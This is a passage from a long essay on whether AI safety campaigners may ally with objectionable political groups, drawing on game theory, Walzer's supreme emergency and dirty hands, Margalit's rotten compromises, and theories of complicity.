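The philosopher David Hume described this problem in the 18th century, in a passage the Encyclopedia quotes. Two farmers have corn that ripens on different days, and each would gain from the other's help. Neither expects the other to return the favour, so neither helps, and both lose their harvests. A deal in which the nationalists support an AI bill this year and the safety group supports one of the nationalists' bills next year has the same structure, and the nationalists would have to trust people who doubt that there will be a next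 year.

The priority version of the argument gives an ally a different reason to worry. People who hold it care about the future, but they may think that reducing the risk of extinction justifies breaking almost any promise. In the earlier merger example, raising the bill's chances by two percentage points was worth 1.6 million lives in expectation. An ally who understands that calculation will expect the safety group to abandon the alliance as soon as it finds a slightly more useful partner.

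A good answer to this is that a group known for dropping its partners will soon have none. A careful believer in the priority version would count that damage in Δ and keep most promises. Some of the most pessimistic people in AI safety also argue that they have no reason to give up their ethics for schemes that won't save the world anyway. But an ally can't easily tell a careful believer from a careless one, and someone who sees a slim chance of success is more dangerous to an ally than someone who sees none.

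Exhaustion can also make a partner unreliable. Campaigners who tell themselves they only have to keep going for three years may abandon slow work for whatever seems quicker, and their good intentions do little to help an ally left with a half-finished campaign.

Potential allies can read what safety campaigners write about them. The LessWrong thread about the National Conservatism conference, which included advice about holding one's nose, was public. One participant warned that American conservatives might be reading it to decide whether they wanted an alliance, and that they had more power to dictate its terms.

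### Allies who get what they wanted

The commenter in that thread who expected the conservatives to desert gave two main reasons. The first was that Trump's movement follows him personally, so an alliance with it has "a single point of failure", and many of the allies would leave if he came out in favour of AI. The second was that many of the speakers seemed angry mainly because AI models' answers conflicted with their politics. Grok, the model built by Elon Musk's xAI, was already an attempt to change that. The commenter thought that if another company released a powerful AI that gave reactionary answers, most of the critics would be satisfied and the rest would have too little influence to matter.

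Repeated games offer little protection here, because the threat of retaliation works only on a partner who still wants what the other side can withhold. An ally whose complaint has been resolved no longer wants that, and may not even feel that leaving is a betrayal.

Miller asked how many Trump supporters the commenter had talked to about AI. The commenter replied that the objection rested on the quotations in the news story and on the movement's past behaviour. The same story contains some evidence against the first reason, since the speakers attacked the AI industry even though Trump had already backed Stargate, a huge data-centre project. But people who speak at a conference of committed nationalists are probably less willing than ordinary voters to change their minds when Trump does.

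The second reason applies much more to some complaints than to others. Another participant listed 11 from the story. An AI company could address the suppression of conservative opinions, or sexual chatbots, by changing its product. It would find it much harder to address mass unemployment, or the power of unaccountable executives, while building the technology as fast as before. Before relying on an ally, a safety group should therefore ask what an AI company could offer to make the ally lose interest, and whether that offer would slow the company down at all. The same question applies to allies on the left. The commenter thought that politically correct AI could appease many liberals, and a union might settle for job guarantees.

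The main reply in the thread, that allies need to agree only on stopping the technology, is better than it may seem, because an ally who really wants a ban gains nothing by sabotaging it. On the ban, the two sides are therefore closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and both prefer it to the hares they could catch alone. Each needs some confidence that the other will turn up, but neither is tempted to cheat. Trust matters more for side promises, such as a truce on other subjects.

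The reply weakens over time, because an ally's reasons are the best guide to how long it will want the ban. A fickle ally may be adequate for a vote next month, since legislators can't take back their votes once the bill has passed, but a licensing system or a treaty needs defenders for years. Even the commenter allowed an exception for people whose only goal was to gain as much time as possible before an inevitable betrayal.

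### One word with several meanings

The allies may mean different things by "stopping", although the thread's reply assumes they mean the same thing. Between 2008 and 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch asked about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), he lists 17 different answers, including introspection, the feeling of being awake and a sense of where one's limbs are. Nearly all the people he asked had agreed that consciousness was valuable, but most seemed surprised to hear what others had said it was.

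Critch uses the term "conflationary alliance" for a group held together by a word that its members understand differently. The group grows because each new meaning brings in people who value it. A clear definition would split the group into factions, so the group tends to resist one, deliberately or out of habit. The interviews behind Critch's conclusion about consciousness are weak evidence, since he took few notes and reported them from memory. One reviewer thought they did not support that conclusion but still found the concept useful.

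Critch suggests, but doesn't argue, that "safety" and "alignment" may be words of this kind. Suppose a parents' group, a union and an AI safety group all demand "safe AI". The parents mean chatbots that won't harm their children, the union means AI that won't replace its members, and the safety group means a limit on the most powerful systems. They could march together for a year without noticing that they want different things. If a legislator then offers a bill that only regulates chatbots for children, the parents have what they wanted and leave the coalition.

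Members of an honest instrumental alliance want the same measure, while members of a conflationary alliance only think they do and find out otherwise when somebody drafts the law. A conflationary alliance can still be good at blocking a bill, because people can vote no without agreeing on what they would prefer, but it is much less suited to passing a strict one. Some AI safety researchers think that the measures they consider adequate, such as an international pause, will be possible only if supporters understand fairly accurately what superintelligence would be. If they are right, a large coalition built around a vague word may have to do much of its persuading after it forms.

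### Terms that limit the damage

A safety group can't remove these dangers, but it can reduce the trust it needs by limiting what it loses if an ally betrays it. Suppose the group believes that its partner will either cooperate until betrayed or defect every time. With Axelrod's payoffs and a 63% chance of another round, cooperating is worthwhile only if the group believes there is at least a 41% chance that the partner is the cooperative kind. If the group can arrange to get $0.80 instead of nothing in a round when it is betrayed, that threshold falls to 12%.

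Keeping their organisations separate is probably the most effective way for allies to bring about that change. If each side keeps its own staff, money and list of supporters, a partner that leaves can take only its own. This makes the groups somewhat less efficient, and they may duplicate each other's work.

A written aim helps with conflation if it names a policy rather than a value. "A licence for every training run above a stated amount of computing power" is much harder to misunderstand than "safe AI". Such specific wording will put some people off at the start, but they would probably have left when the bill appeared. It also makes a breach easier to recognise and limits the agreement to one subject, which suits groups that want to stay nonpartisan.

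Disclosing funding lets each side see early whether an AI company or a political party is paying the other. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* notes that people are more likely to cooperate when others can observe their decisions. But disclosure can drive away useful partners who don't want their own members to know about the alliance. Secrets may come out anyway, as FLI's letter to Nya Dagbladet did, so a group that is unwilling to have an alliance made public should probably not enter it.

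A ban on exclusive commitments lets the safety group work with its partner's opponents, so it has someone to turn to if the partner leaves. But the partner has the same freedom and may find it easier to leave. Neither side has much reason to stay in an alliance it can abandon without losing anything.

Allies who agree in advance on the conditions for leaving are less likely to quarrel about whether a departure was a betrayal. The conditions should be events rather than a fixed date, because as a known end date approaches, each side has less future cooperation to lose by betraying the other. A notice period briefly creates the same problem, so the two sides should avoid sharing anything sensitive during it.

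### An agreement and an election

Suppose the safety group and the nationalists from the licensing example sign a two-page agreement in January, instead of merging, to seek a law requiring licences for the largest AI training runs. Each side keeps its own organisation, publicly discloses any gift from an AI company or political party within two weeks, and may work with anyone else. They meet every month, and either may leave after giving 30 days' public notice, or immediately if the other endorses a substitute bill that doesn't require licences. As before, the bill has a 35% chance of passing if both groups campaign for it and 20% if only the safety group does.

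In November the nationalists' favourite party wins the election. The new president announces a national AI model that will respect traditional values, and offers the nationalists' chairman a seat on its advisory board if he supports a voluntary code instead of licences. The chairman accepts. He has switched sides and the AI's politics have changed, as the commenter on LessWrong feared.

The safety group leaves the same day and publishes the clause that the chairman broke. It keeps its donors, and he can't use its name to promote the voluntary code. It has also been working with a nurses' union that the nationalists disliked, so it isn't left alone. Some nationalist members who joined because they feared for their jobs quote the written aim against their own chairman. But the new government opposes licences, and the bill's chances fall to 10%. No agreement between campaign groups could have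 prevented that. If the two groups had merged, the chairman would have decided for both, and the safety group's donors would have received a letter recommending the code.

Suppose the other party wins. The new government is friendly to licences but wants the safety group to denounce the nationalists first, and the group thinks this would raise the bill's chances by two percentage points. The agreement doesn't forbid it. The nationalists would have been wise to ask for a clause that did, especially if they had heard the group say that later harms hardly matter.

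If they did get such a clause, the group could break it at once for the sake of those 1.6 million lives, but it would do so in front of the nurses' union and everyone else whose help it might need when a later government tries to repeal the law. If the clause applies only while the agreement lasts, the group could instead give notice, wait 30 days and then say what it thinks of the nationalists. The government might not wait that long, but a group that expects the world to last five years should at least ask it to.

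## Whether an emergency lifts moral limits on alliances

If the safety group breaks its promise to the nationalists to save 1.6 million expected lives, it claims that stakes this high excuse it from a rule it would normally keep. Premise 4 of the argument, that no moral limit forbids the alliance, often depends on the same claim. Philosophers have examined this claim most closely in writing about war, where governments have used it to defend far worse acts.

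### Near enough and terrible enough

The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the claim its best-known form. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that armies may not deliberately kill civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrows from Winston Churchill. Early in the Second World War, Britain seemed close to losing to Nazi Germany and had little hope of avoiding defeat by fighting within the rules. Walzer concluded, with some hesitation, that it was right to bomb German cities at that stage. He condemned the later raids because by then Germany was no longer going to win.

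In a supreme emergency, the danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", a phrase that *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (Sandin, 2008) quotes from the book. Even then, a government may break the rule only if it has no other hope of preventing the disaster.

Human extinction easily passes the test of enormity. In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, Primoratz (2010) finds that Walzer's descriptions of a terrible enough danger range from a threat to morality itself to a threat to one community's freedom. Primoratz considers both too vague. He would accept only the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land, and extinction would exterminate every people. A future in which people survive under AI control is a harder case. Primoratz leaves out enslavement partly because enslaved people can still hope to be free. A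 permanent loss of control would end that hope, but an advocate would have to show that the loss was permanent.

Nearness is more difficult, and Walzer discusses it in an earlier chapter on when a country may attack an enemy that has not yet attacked it. He requires a clear intent to injure, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk, but the enemy need not be minutes away. His example is Israel in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops on Israel's border, closed a strait to Israeli ships and declared that the aim of any war would be to destroy Israel. Israelis were digging thousands of graves before any war had begun. Yet Walzer insists that fear alone gives no right to strike first.

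Those conditions concern starting a war, so they fit AI only roughly. AI companies are preparing to build more powerful systems, and waiting may be dangerous if nobody can undo a mistake, but no company is trying to kill everyone. Sandin considers whether a supreme emergency needs an enemy, using the example of farmers who unknowingly breed a deadly flu. He thinks Walzer's doctrine could cover such a case, but doubts that the doctrine is defensible even against an enemy. Walzer gives so much weight to a community's survival that he might allow a small community to save itself by an act that killed far more people scattered across the rest of the world. That objection loses its force if every community is about to end.

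Five years is also a long time by the standards of 1967. It includes at least two US congressional elections, and a campaign can find other allies or change its demands in that time. Someone who is rightly frightened by a five-year forecast may still be wrong to think that no acceptable options remain.

### Dirty hands

Walzer (1973) argues in *Political Action* that a moral rule still counts even when a leader is right to break it. He imagines a newly elected leader who has always condemned torture. Terrorists have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and the leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where they are. Walzer thinks this is the right decision but also a moral crime, and that the leader ought to feel guilty because he is guilty. He calls this the problem of "dirty hands", after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

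Walzer's other example is much closer to an alliance. A decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest ward boss, a local politician who controls votes. Walzer hopes the candidate will make the deal, and wants him in particular to do it because he has scruples about it.

The candidate may feel unclean bargaining with this man. Walzer says such a feeling is not important by itself, and would presumably say the same to the LessWrong commenter who advised holding one's nose. But the candidate may also have reasons to object. His supporters may trust him because they think he refuses such deals. He may suspect that he wants the office more than the reforms, or fear that the deal will keep him from carrying them out. He may also think the deal is dishonest. An advocate of alliances who has overcome their disgust still has to answer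 these objections.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Walzer later came to think that only a danger to a community's survival could justify dirty hands. That would rule out the deal with the ward boss, so anyone who cites Walzer to defend ordinary political bargains has to rely on his 1973 view.

A leader with dirty hands also owes something afterwards. Walzer distrusts politicians who talk about how much their hard choices make them suffer, because they set their own punishment. He prefers the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who accept execution for a killing they believe was right, although he admits that politicians seldom face anyone who could punish them. In a footnote he mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that a person who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. A safety group that merged with the nationalists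 might, for example, pay for lawyers to defend naturalised citizens' right to vote. The nationalists would hate this, but a group that finds it absurd probably doesn't believe the merger wronged anyone.

### Where the limit gives way

Walzer's position is a form of threshold deontology. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. Threshold deontologists agree, but only until the stakes pass a certain level. Beyond that level, they judge acts only by their results, as consequentialists always do.

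Sandin mentions the standard objections. Any particular threshold seems arbitrary. If results can justify torture when a million lives are at stake, it is hard to explain why they count for nothing when 900,000 are. People who get used to making exceptions may also start making them too early.

Extinction also creates a problem for moral limits that can be broken when enough lives are at stake. Suppose a safety group thinks it may break a serious promise only to save at least a million lives. With eight billion people alive, anything that lowers the probability of extinction by 0.0125 percentage points saves a million lives in expectation. Even a threshold of 100 million lives requires a reduction of only 1.25 percentage points. If expected lives are what count, the rule will hardly ever restrain a campaigner who thinks about extinction all day.

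One solution is to require a reasonable chance that breaking the rule will prevent the disaster. In the 37% version of the merger, the gain over separate campaigns was 0.02 percentage points, so merging would prevent extinction in one case out of 5,000. In the other 4,999, the group would have helped the nationalists against naturalised immigrants without affecting whether humanity survived.

The philosopher Brian Orend's rules for supreme emergencies, which he presents as practical advice for surviving, include last resort, a public declaration of intent, and a reasonable probability of success. Sandin objects to the last of these as practical advice, because someone facing certain death should take even a very small chance. But he thinks it makes sense as a moral rule, because it would be wrong to expose innocent farmers to great risks to reduce everyone else's risk very slightly. Requiring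 a reasonable probability of success is the most promising way to keep enormous stakes from automatically meeting the threshold for setting moral limits aside. An uncomfortable result is that a thousand groups could each refuse a small wrong when those wrongs together would have done a great deal of good.

### Churchill and Stalin

Advocates of unlikely alliances often cite Britain's alliance with the Soviet Union. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and Churchill promised it help in a broadcast the same day. He had opposed communism for 25 years and told his listeners, "I will unsay no word that I have spoken about it."

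The ally, Stalin's government, had by then killed far more people than Hitler's, according to a 2010 review in The New York Review of Books of *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, by the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit. About six million people died in the famine of 1932–33 alone, and the purge of 1937–38 killed 700,000.

Margalit nevertheless thinks Churchill was right to ally with Stalin, because Nazism was "radical evil", which attacked morality itself by denying that all people share a common humanity. Soviet communism still promised, at least in theory, a better life for everyone. Margalit doesn't call Stalin the lesser evil, since by ordinary standards of decency Stalin's government in the 1930s was not. The reviewer agreed that the alliance was right, but argued that Lenin too had denied whole classes of people the protection of morality, which would make Churchill's choice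 the lesser of two radical evils.

Someone who wants to use the alliance as a precedent for AI needs the reviewer's reason more than Margalit's. The reviewer's simpler thought, that one may accept a terrible ally to prevent something worse, applies to AI too. Margalit's defence of Churchill doesn't obviously apply, because a reckless AI company does not reject the idea of common humanity.

### Rotten compromises

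Margalit writes mainly about agreements that nobody should make, which he calls "rotten compromises". He developed the idea in lectures in 2005, published as *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2006). A rotten compromise establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation, where humiliation means treating people as if they were not human. The victims usually have no part in the agreement. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), he said that people must avoid rotten compromises "come what may", but that they are a tiny fraction of political compromises. Shabby compromises are bad but not absolutely forbidden.

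A compromise can also be rotten because of the partner. Margalit thinks the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Germany, was rotten because Hitler signed it. He thinks the same terms might have been defensible if a decent German government had asked for them.

Margalit accepts the wartime alliance with Stalin but not the Yalta agreement, which the Allies made with him in 1945. Yalta accepted Stalin's cruel rule over Eastern Europe. It also led British and American forces to send more than two million people to the Soviet Union, many of them against their will. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, argued that this was necessary to keep good relations with Stalin and get Allied prisoners home, but Margalit found "not a shred of evidence" that a refusal would have ended the alliance. A group can accept an ally without accepting everything the ally later asks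 for, though this is easy to forget when the group is afraid of losing the ally. Engelsberg Ideas' *Winston Churchill, arch-pragmatist* suggests that Churchill forgot it, because he assumed throughout the war that he had to make concessions to keep Stalin's loyalty, "even if others bore the brunt".

In the 2005 lectures, Margalit calls the "come what may" in his ban on rotten compromises an overstatement and allows one exception, for a rotten compromise that prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. Taken literally, the exception wouldn't cover preventing a painless extinction, which would be neither cruel nor humiliating. He can hardly have intended this, since he wants to protect shared humanity and extinction would leave none. When an audience member at the Carnegie Council asked about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, he said that a deal with such a regime might be acceptable if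 the regime was coercing the other side, but admitted that he had no general answer.

Margalit also sets a time limit on such compromises. The American founders accepted slavery in their constitution and let the import of slaves continue until 1808. Even if they believed that the union would eventually end slavery, Margalit argues, the people who suffered under the compromise needed a prospect of freedom within about a generation. Otherwise the founders were sacrificing living people to benefit those not yet born. A group that justifies harm to today's immigrants by pointing to billions of future people is open to the same objection. A short horizon helps the group's case, because if extinction is only a few years away, the immigrants would die too.

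Few potential allies in American politics are asking anyone to establish an inhuman regime. Margalit would probably call a merger with the nationalists shabby rather than rotten, depending on what the nationalists planned to do to the people they disenfranchised. A neo-Nazi organisation differs because it denies common humanity much as Hitler did. If Margalit is right about Munich, the rule "work with anyone" is wrong, however modest the joint project.

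### What Churchill had

Churchill could point to German armies that had already conquered most of Western Europe and were advancing into the Soviet Union. The danger from AI is much harder to see, and forecasters disagree widely about it. An advocate who predicts disaster may be right without being able to show it, but then other people have less reason to accept wrongs justified by that prediction.

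There was also no substitute for Stalin as an ally, because the United States had not entered the war and no other country could fight the German army on the scale that the Soviet Union could. A safety group looking for a right-wing partner can usually choose among churches, parents' groups, individual senators and nationalists, so it has to explain why it needs to work with the worst of them.

Churchill led a government that answered to Parliament. Walzer's tradition, just war theory, normally requires a legitimate authority to decide on war. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Walzer accepted this condition but noted that people had recently questioned it. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady wonders why only states should be able to plead a supreme emergency. Primoratz agrees with him that a stateless people threatened with extermination has as good a claim as a state, but doubts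 that corporations and individuals do. A small campaign group funded by donors would have to argue that it acts for humanity, even though most people have never heard of it.

The war also had a recognisable end. Within days of Germany's surrender in May 1945, Churchill asked his military chiefs whether British and American troops could drive the Soviets out of Eastern and Central Europe, and they thought it impossible. The people of Eastern Europe lived with the results of the emergency for more than forty years after it ended.

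These differences weaken the precedent but don't make it irrelevant, because most advocates want much less than Churchill did. He sent weapons to a dictator, while they might sign a letter that Steve Bannon has also signed, which doesn't require a parliament's approval.

### Whether an alliance needs an emergency

This suggests that most alliances can be justified without an emergency. The philosopher Bernard Williams included "temporary coalition with the distasteful" in a list of morally disagreeable things that politicians have to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether everything on such lists is wrong. A prime minister who passes over a better-qualified friend to give a job to a competent member of a coalition partner's party has done something disappointing, but nothing close to torture or murder.

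On this view, a safety group should simply weigh what an alliance achieves against the harm it does. If the nationalists campaign separately for the licensing bill, the group wrongs nobody by campaigning too. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, argues that even a supreme emergency needs no special rules, because the ordinary conditions for justifying a violation of rights already cover it. An advocate who defends a joint letter by claiming an emergency also makes the case harder to prove, because the justification then depends on a disputed forecast.

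The opposite view is more persuasive for alliances near the bottom of the earlier table. A merger could give money, staff and a mailing list to people who want to take away other people's votes. If the safety group simply weighs that harm against extinction, extinction will outweigh it nearly every time, for the same reason that the million-life threshold was so easy to pass. Requiring a real emergency then restricts the group, because it must show that the danger is near and that no better option exists before it starts counting lives. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) distinguishes rotten compromises from "dirty" ones, which politicians ought to make even though they involve wrongdoing. A merger might be a dirty compromise, but a joint letter usually involves no wrongdoing at all.

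Some cases fall in between. Aid agencies in refugee camps have found that armed factions steal or exploit their food and medicine. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein says such agencies have "spattered" hands, because the dirt comes from what other people do. A group is often in a similar position when its ally misuses the attention the alliance brings, and how much of the blame the group then shares is a question of complicity.

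### Judging one's own emergency

People who want an alliance are badly placed to decide whether there is an emergency that justifies it. Stephen Nathanson, a critic of Walzer, points out that many Americans would have called the situation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 a supreme emergency, although it came nowhere near Walzer's standard. Osama bin Laden's supporters probably thought they faced one too. Primoratz replies that people can misapply any moral rule. They can, but misapplying a rule that permits terrible acts does more damage.

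The other side can make the same claim. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether the idea of supreme emergency must apply neutrally, so that an enemy could use it too. An AI company that believes a rival is about to build a dangerous system can say that only winning the race will save us, so it must work with any government or investor who will help. Most safety campaigners would reject this argument from a company, so they should at least check that their own version is better.

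*Contracting for Catastrophe* explains that some constitutions divide the power to declare a state of emergency by requiring more than one body to approve it, while others, such as Kazakhstan's, leave the decision to the head of the executive. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who supported the Nazis, thought that whoever decides on the exception is the real ruler. A campaign group could divide this power too, by asking people who don't want the alliance and have no friends in it whether the group's evidence of an emergency is good enough. It should do this before it meets the ally's donors.

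An emergency may also never end. The Roman republic gave dictators emergency power only temporarily, according to the Gifford Lectures. Yet Walzer himself ends up treating nuclear deterrence as a permanent emergency, according to a SuperSummary study guide, because he condemns the threat of nuclear war but has no other way to keep the peace. AI could easily become a permanent emergency too. Once people know how to build a dangerous system, that knowledge will last for decades, and each new model could give campaigners a reason to renew an alliance they had called temporary. A group can limit this risk by requiring a new decision to continue the alliance once the bill has passed or failed.

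### Deception and violence

The most serious objection to the argument is that its premises seem to justify much more than alliances. They seem to support lying to Congress about an experiment or attacking a data centre, since the catastrophe would still be near, the act might lower its probability, and the harm would look small beside eight billion lives. Walzer's doctrine makes this worse because it permits killing civilians, which is far more than someone needs permission for when defending a decision to share a stage.

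Defenders usually answer that an act must be proportionate and necessary. The proportionality requirement rules out very little here, because almost nothing seems disproportionate to someone who expects the act to prevent extinction.

The requirement of necessity is a stronger restraint. In a democracy, people who fear AI can vote, publish, sue, lobby and protest. Walzer rejects terrorism in democracies for this reason, as Primoratz notes. But the restraint weakens as lawful campaigns fail, and the necessity version of the argument starts from the belief that acceptable methods are not enough, which a desperate person will find easiest to believe when it is most dangerous to do so.

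Violence and deception would also probably backfire. An attack on a laboratory would turn the public against everyone who worries about AI, and a forged result would discredit the real ones. These are good reasons to avoid both, but they depend on predictions, and someone might persuade themselves that their own lie would stay hidden.

The better reply is that premise 4 still applies in an emergency. Campaigning beside someone for a good bill generally doesn't wrong people directly, as killing or deceiving them does. A group can therefore defend an ordinary alliance while keeping firm rules against violence and lying, because its defence doesn't rely on high stakes suspending those rules. But the group then can't use the emergency to excuse alliances that do wrong people.

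### Keeping rules in despair

Some of the people most afraid of AI defend rules of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that evolution has shaped people to believe they are acting for the good of others when their actions will benefit themselves. A revolutionary sincerely plans to take power for everyone's sake and then behaves much like the last ruler. People who know this about themselves have a consequentialist reason to distrust their own consequentialist reasoning. A reader of the essay's rerun compared a tribe that forbids cheating to seize power, even when the tribe would benefit, with one that allows it in that case. The reader expected the first to do better, presumably because the second would have many cheats who were sure their case was the exception.

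In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that there are things a person shouldn't do even when they seem right. When someone finds a convincing argument for a terrible act, the argument is usually more likely to contain a mistake than to have identified a real exception. A rule against such an act therefore protects people only if they follow it even when it seems wrong.

His *Death with Dignity*, posted on April Fools' Day 2022, applies a similar attitude to a nearly hopeless situation. It proposes that people judge their work by how much it improves the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. By that measure, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. Yudkowsky still argues against wild schemes, because they generally don't improve the odds even slightly. He also warns against relying on a convenient assumption that is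 probably false, because people who do so stop planning for the world they actually live in.

Paul Christiano, who is much less pessimistic, explains how he makes decisions in *Integrity for Consequentialists* (2016). He chooses the act whose consequences he would like best if choosing it caused everyone to know that he is the kind of person who would choose it. So when he considers breaking a promise, he counts the harm from the other person having known all along that he would break it, even if in reality nobody will ever find out.

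Yudkowsky's reasons apply only partly to alliances. An invitation to speak beside a famous politician is flattering, and a campaigner who accepts may sincerely believe that only the cause matters, which is a good reason to let someone else check the decision. But refusing can be just as self-serving, since it pleases the campaigner's friends and makes the campaigner look principled. Yudkowsky most strongly defends rules against acts that nearly every society condemns, such as murder and fraud. There is no comparable rule against helping a political opponent pass a good law, and politics would be much worse if there were.

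Christiano's test covers any choice, including the choice of an ally. A public alliance mostly passes, because everyone knows about it anyway, while a secret one may not. The slogan does worse than any particular alliance, because a group that would work with anyone has to imagine its immigrant employees knowing that it would join people who want to take away their vote if the expected benefit were large enough. But the test only adds to the reasons against an alliance and doesn't forbid any, so someone who weighs eight billion lives against those reasons can still persuade themselves to go ahead.

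It is most useful when applied to the promise to the nationalists. If they had known that the safety group would break its word to gain two percentage points, they might never have signed the agreement. Working alongside them had raised the bill's chances by 15 percentage points.

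## Complicity and the people who bear the cost

The nationalists also want to take the vote away from naturalised immigrants. If they succeed, the safety group that campaigned beside them for the licensing bill will probably say that this was never its cause. That may not clear it of responsibility. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person share responsibility for someone else's wrong, and the answer affects which alliances the group can defend.

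### Taking part and contributing

In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine explains that members of a group can do terrible harm together while each truthfully says that it would have happened anyway. This is a problem for the usual assumption that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled it.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for any wrong they intentionally take part in, whether or not their own part changed the result. Their accountability rests on a "participatory intention", the intention to do one's share of something a group is doing together. If one friend brings the wine to a picnic and another brings the cheese, each acts for the sake of the picnic, and each can say "we did it".

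Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, discusses Kutz's example of Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose laboratory gets its money from the US Defense Department. The military will probably use her work in weapons, but she insists that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the department's project. Pauer-Studer thinks he relies too much on psychology, because someone good at self-deception can believe such a story. She would ask whether the story is coherent, given the organisation's rules and purposes. "I only work on the AI bill" is coherent from an employee of a separate safety group, but much less so from an employee of a merged organisation that also campaigns to disenfranchise immigrants.

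Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that a person can be complicit in another's wrong without joining in. The person need only contribute to it voluntarily, while knowing, or having no excuse for not knowing, that the act contributes and that the other person is doing wrong. Someone who signs a cheque, foreseeing that the recipient will buy weapons and kill people with them, is complicit even without wanting anyone to die. Lepora and Goodin accuse Kutz of confusing participation with contribution. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door, for example, contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. But Kutz has a separate chapter on "facilitation", which means helping with a wrong without intending to promote it, so the dispute is partly about what to call help from outside.

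For Lepora and Goodin, complicity is a matter of degree. A contribution counts for more if the wrong is unlikely to happen without it, if few other decisions stand between it and the wrong, and if nobody can reverse it. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility depends on how freely people acted and how much they knew. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not responsible for it, and so is not to blame. A campaigner who dislikes the nationalists' voting plan avoids only the blame that comes from sharing its purpose. If the plan is bad enough, even a small contribution to it still carries some blame.

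The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Complicity and causality* that no one can be an accomplice to a wrong without making a difference to it. Lepora and Goodin are less strict and also count acts that might have made a difference. If four marksmen in a firing squad hit the victim's heart at the same moment, none of them changed the outcome, but each would have if the other three guns had jammed. Similarly, if four respected organisations appear with an extremist, each can say that the other three would have made him respectable without its help.

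### A signature, a stage and a grant

People who sign a joint statement are taking part in a joint project, so on Kutz's account they all share responsibility for any wrong they call for in it. But signing a statement about AI doesn't make anyone a participant in the nationalists' plans for the vote. Lepora and Goodin reach much the same conclusion for a different reason. They call keeping close company with wrongdoers "consorting", and they count it as complicity only if it contributes to the wrong, which adding one more name to a long list seldom does.

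A shared stage gives the ally more. On Kutz's account, the speakers take part in giving the nationalists' chairman an audience, but not in what he later does with his fame. Lepora and Goodin would count the fame as a contribution if it foreseeably wins support for the voting plan. The organiser who invited the chairman contributes more than a speaker who only found the chairman's name on the programme. The organiser also had time to find out what the chairman stands for, so ignorance is a weak excuse.

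The two accounts differ most over money. Suppose the nationalists have $1 million and plan to spend $400,000 of it on the AI bill and $600,000 on the voting plan. The safety group gives them $300,000, strictly for the bill. The nationalists then spend $500,000 on the bill, only $200,000 of it their own, and move the $200,000 they saved to the voting plan. The grant was spent on the bill as agreed, but two-thirds of it has in effect paid for disenfranchisement. On Kutz's account the safety group joined only the campaign for the bill, while on Lepora and Goodin's it contributed $200,000 to the voting plan and should have foreseen this.

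How much a grant matters also depends on what the recipient could do without it. The $100,000 that the Future of Life Institute offered Nya Dagbladet's foundation was more than ten times the foundation's starting funds. The same sum would hardly change what a rich national organisation could do. A small extremist group can therefore be a worse choice for a grant than a large one, even if its views are no more extreme.

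Lepora and Goodin say that a complicit person has "a case to answer", but may be able to justify what they did. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their book, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who kept company with Nazis and contributed to their war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews. Lepora and Goodin reject the excuse that pure intentions make the contribution harmless. A safety group that funds the nationalists may be right on balance, but it has to count the harm to immigrants as harm it helped to cause.

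### People outside the bargain

The safety group gets help passing its bill, and the nationalists get attention or money. The immigrants who might lose the right to vote get no say. The group has a much weaker claim to risk other people's rights than to risk its own reputation. It could add the immigrants' losses to R, the later cost in the acceptance condition, but the total would not show who bore them.

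Some real allies bring harm of this kind. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, has pledged to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships", according to the World Socialist Web Site. If the appearance makes her more popular, immigrants will suffer for it more than anyone on the programme.

A defender of the alliance can reply that the immigrants would die in the catastrophe too. In the licensing example, the nationalists' separate campaign lowered everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points. Suppose campaigning beside the safety group also makes the nationalists look more respectable and raises the chance that their voting plan succeeds by 0.2 points. Each immigrant then faces a 1 in 500 greater chance of losing the vote in exchange for a roughly 1 in 670 smaller chance of being killed, a trade nearly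 anyone would accept.

The merger is a much worse deal for immigrants. Its most favourable version lowered the risk of extinction by a further 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. Suppose the safety group's staff and donor list raise the voting plan's chances by another two points, or 1 in 50. The merger then benefits an immigrant only if losing the vote is less than a hundredth as bad as dying. Immigrants would disagree about whether it is, since some expect deportations to follow once they can't vote, and the safety group is badly placed to answer for them.

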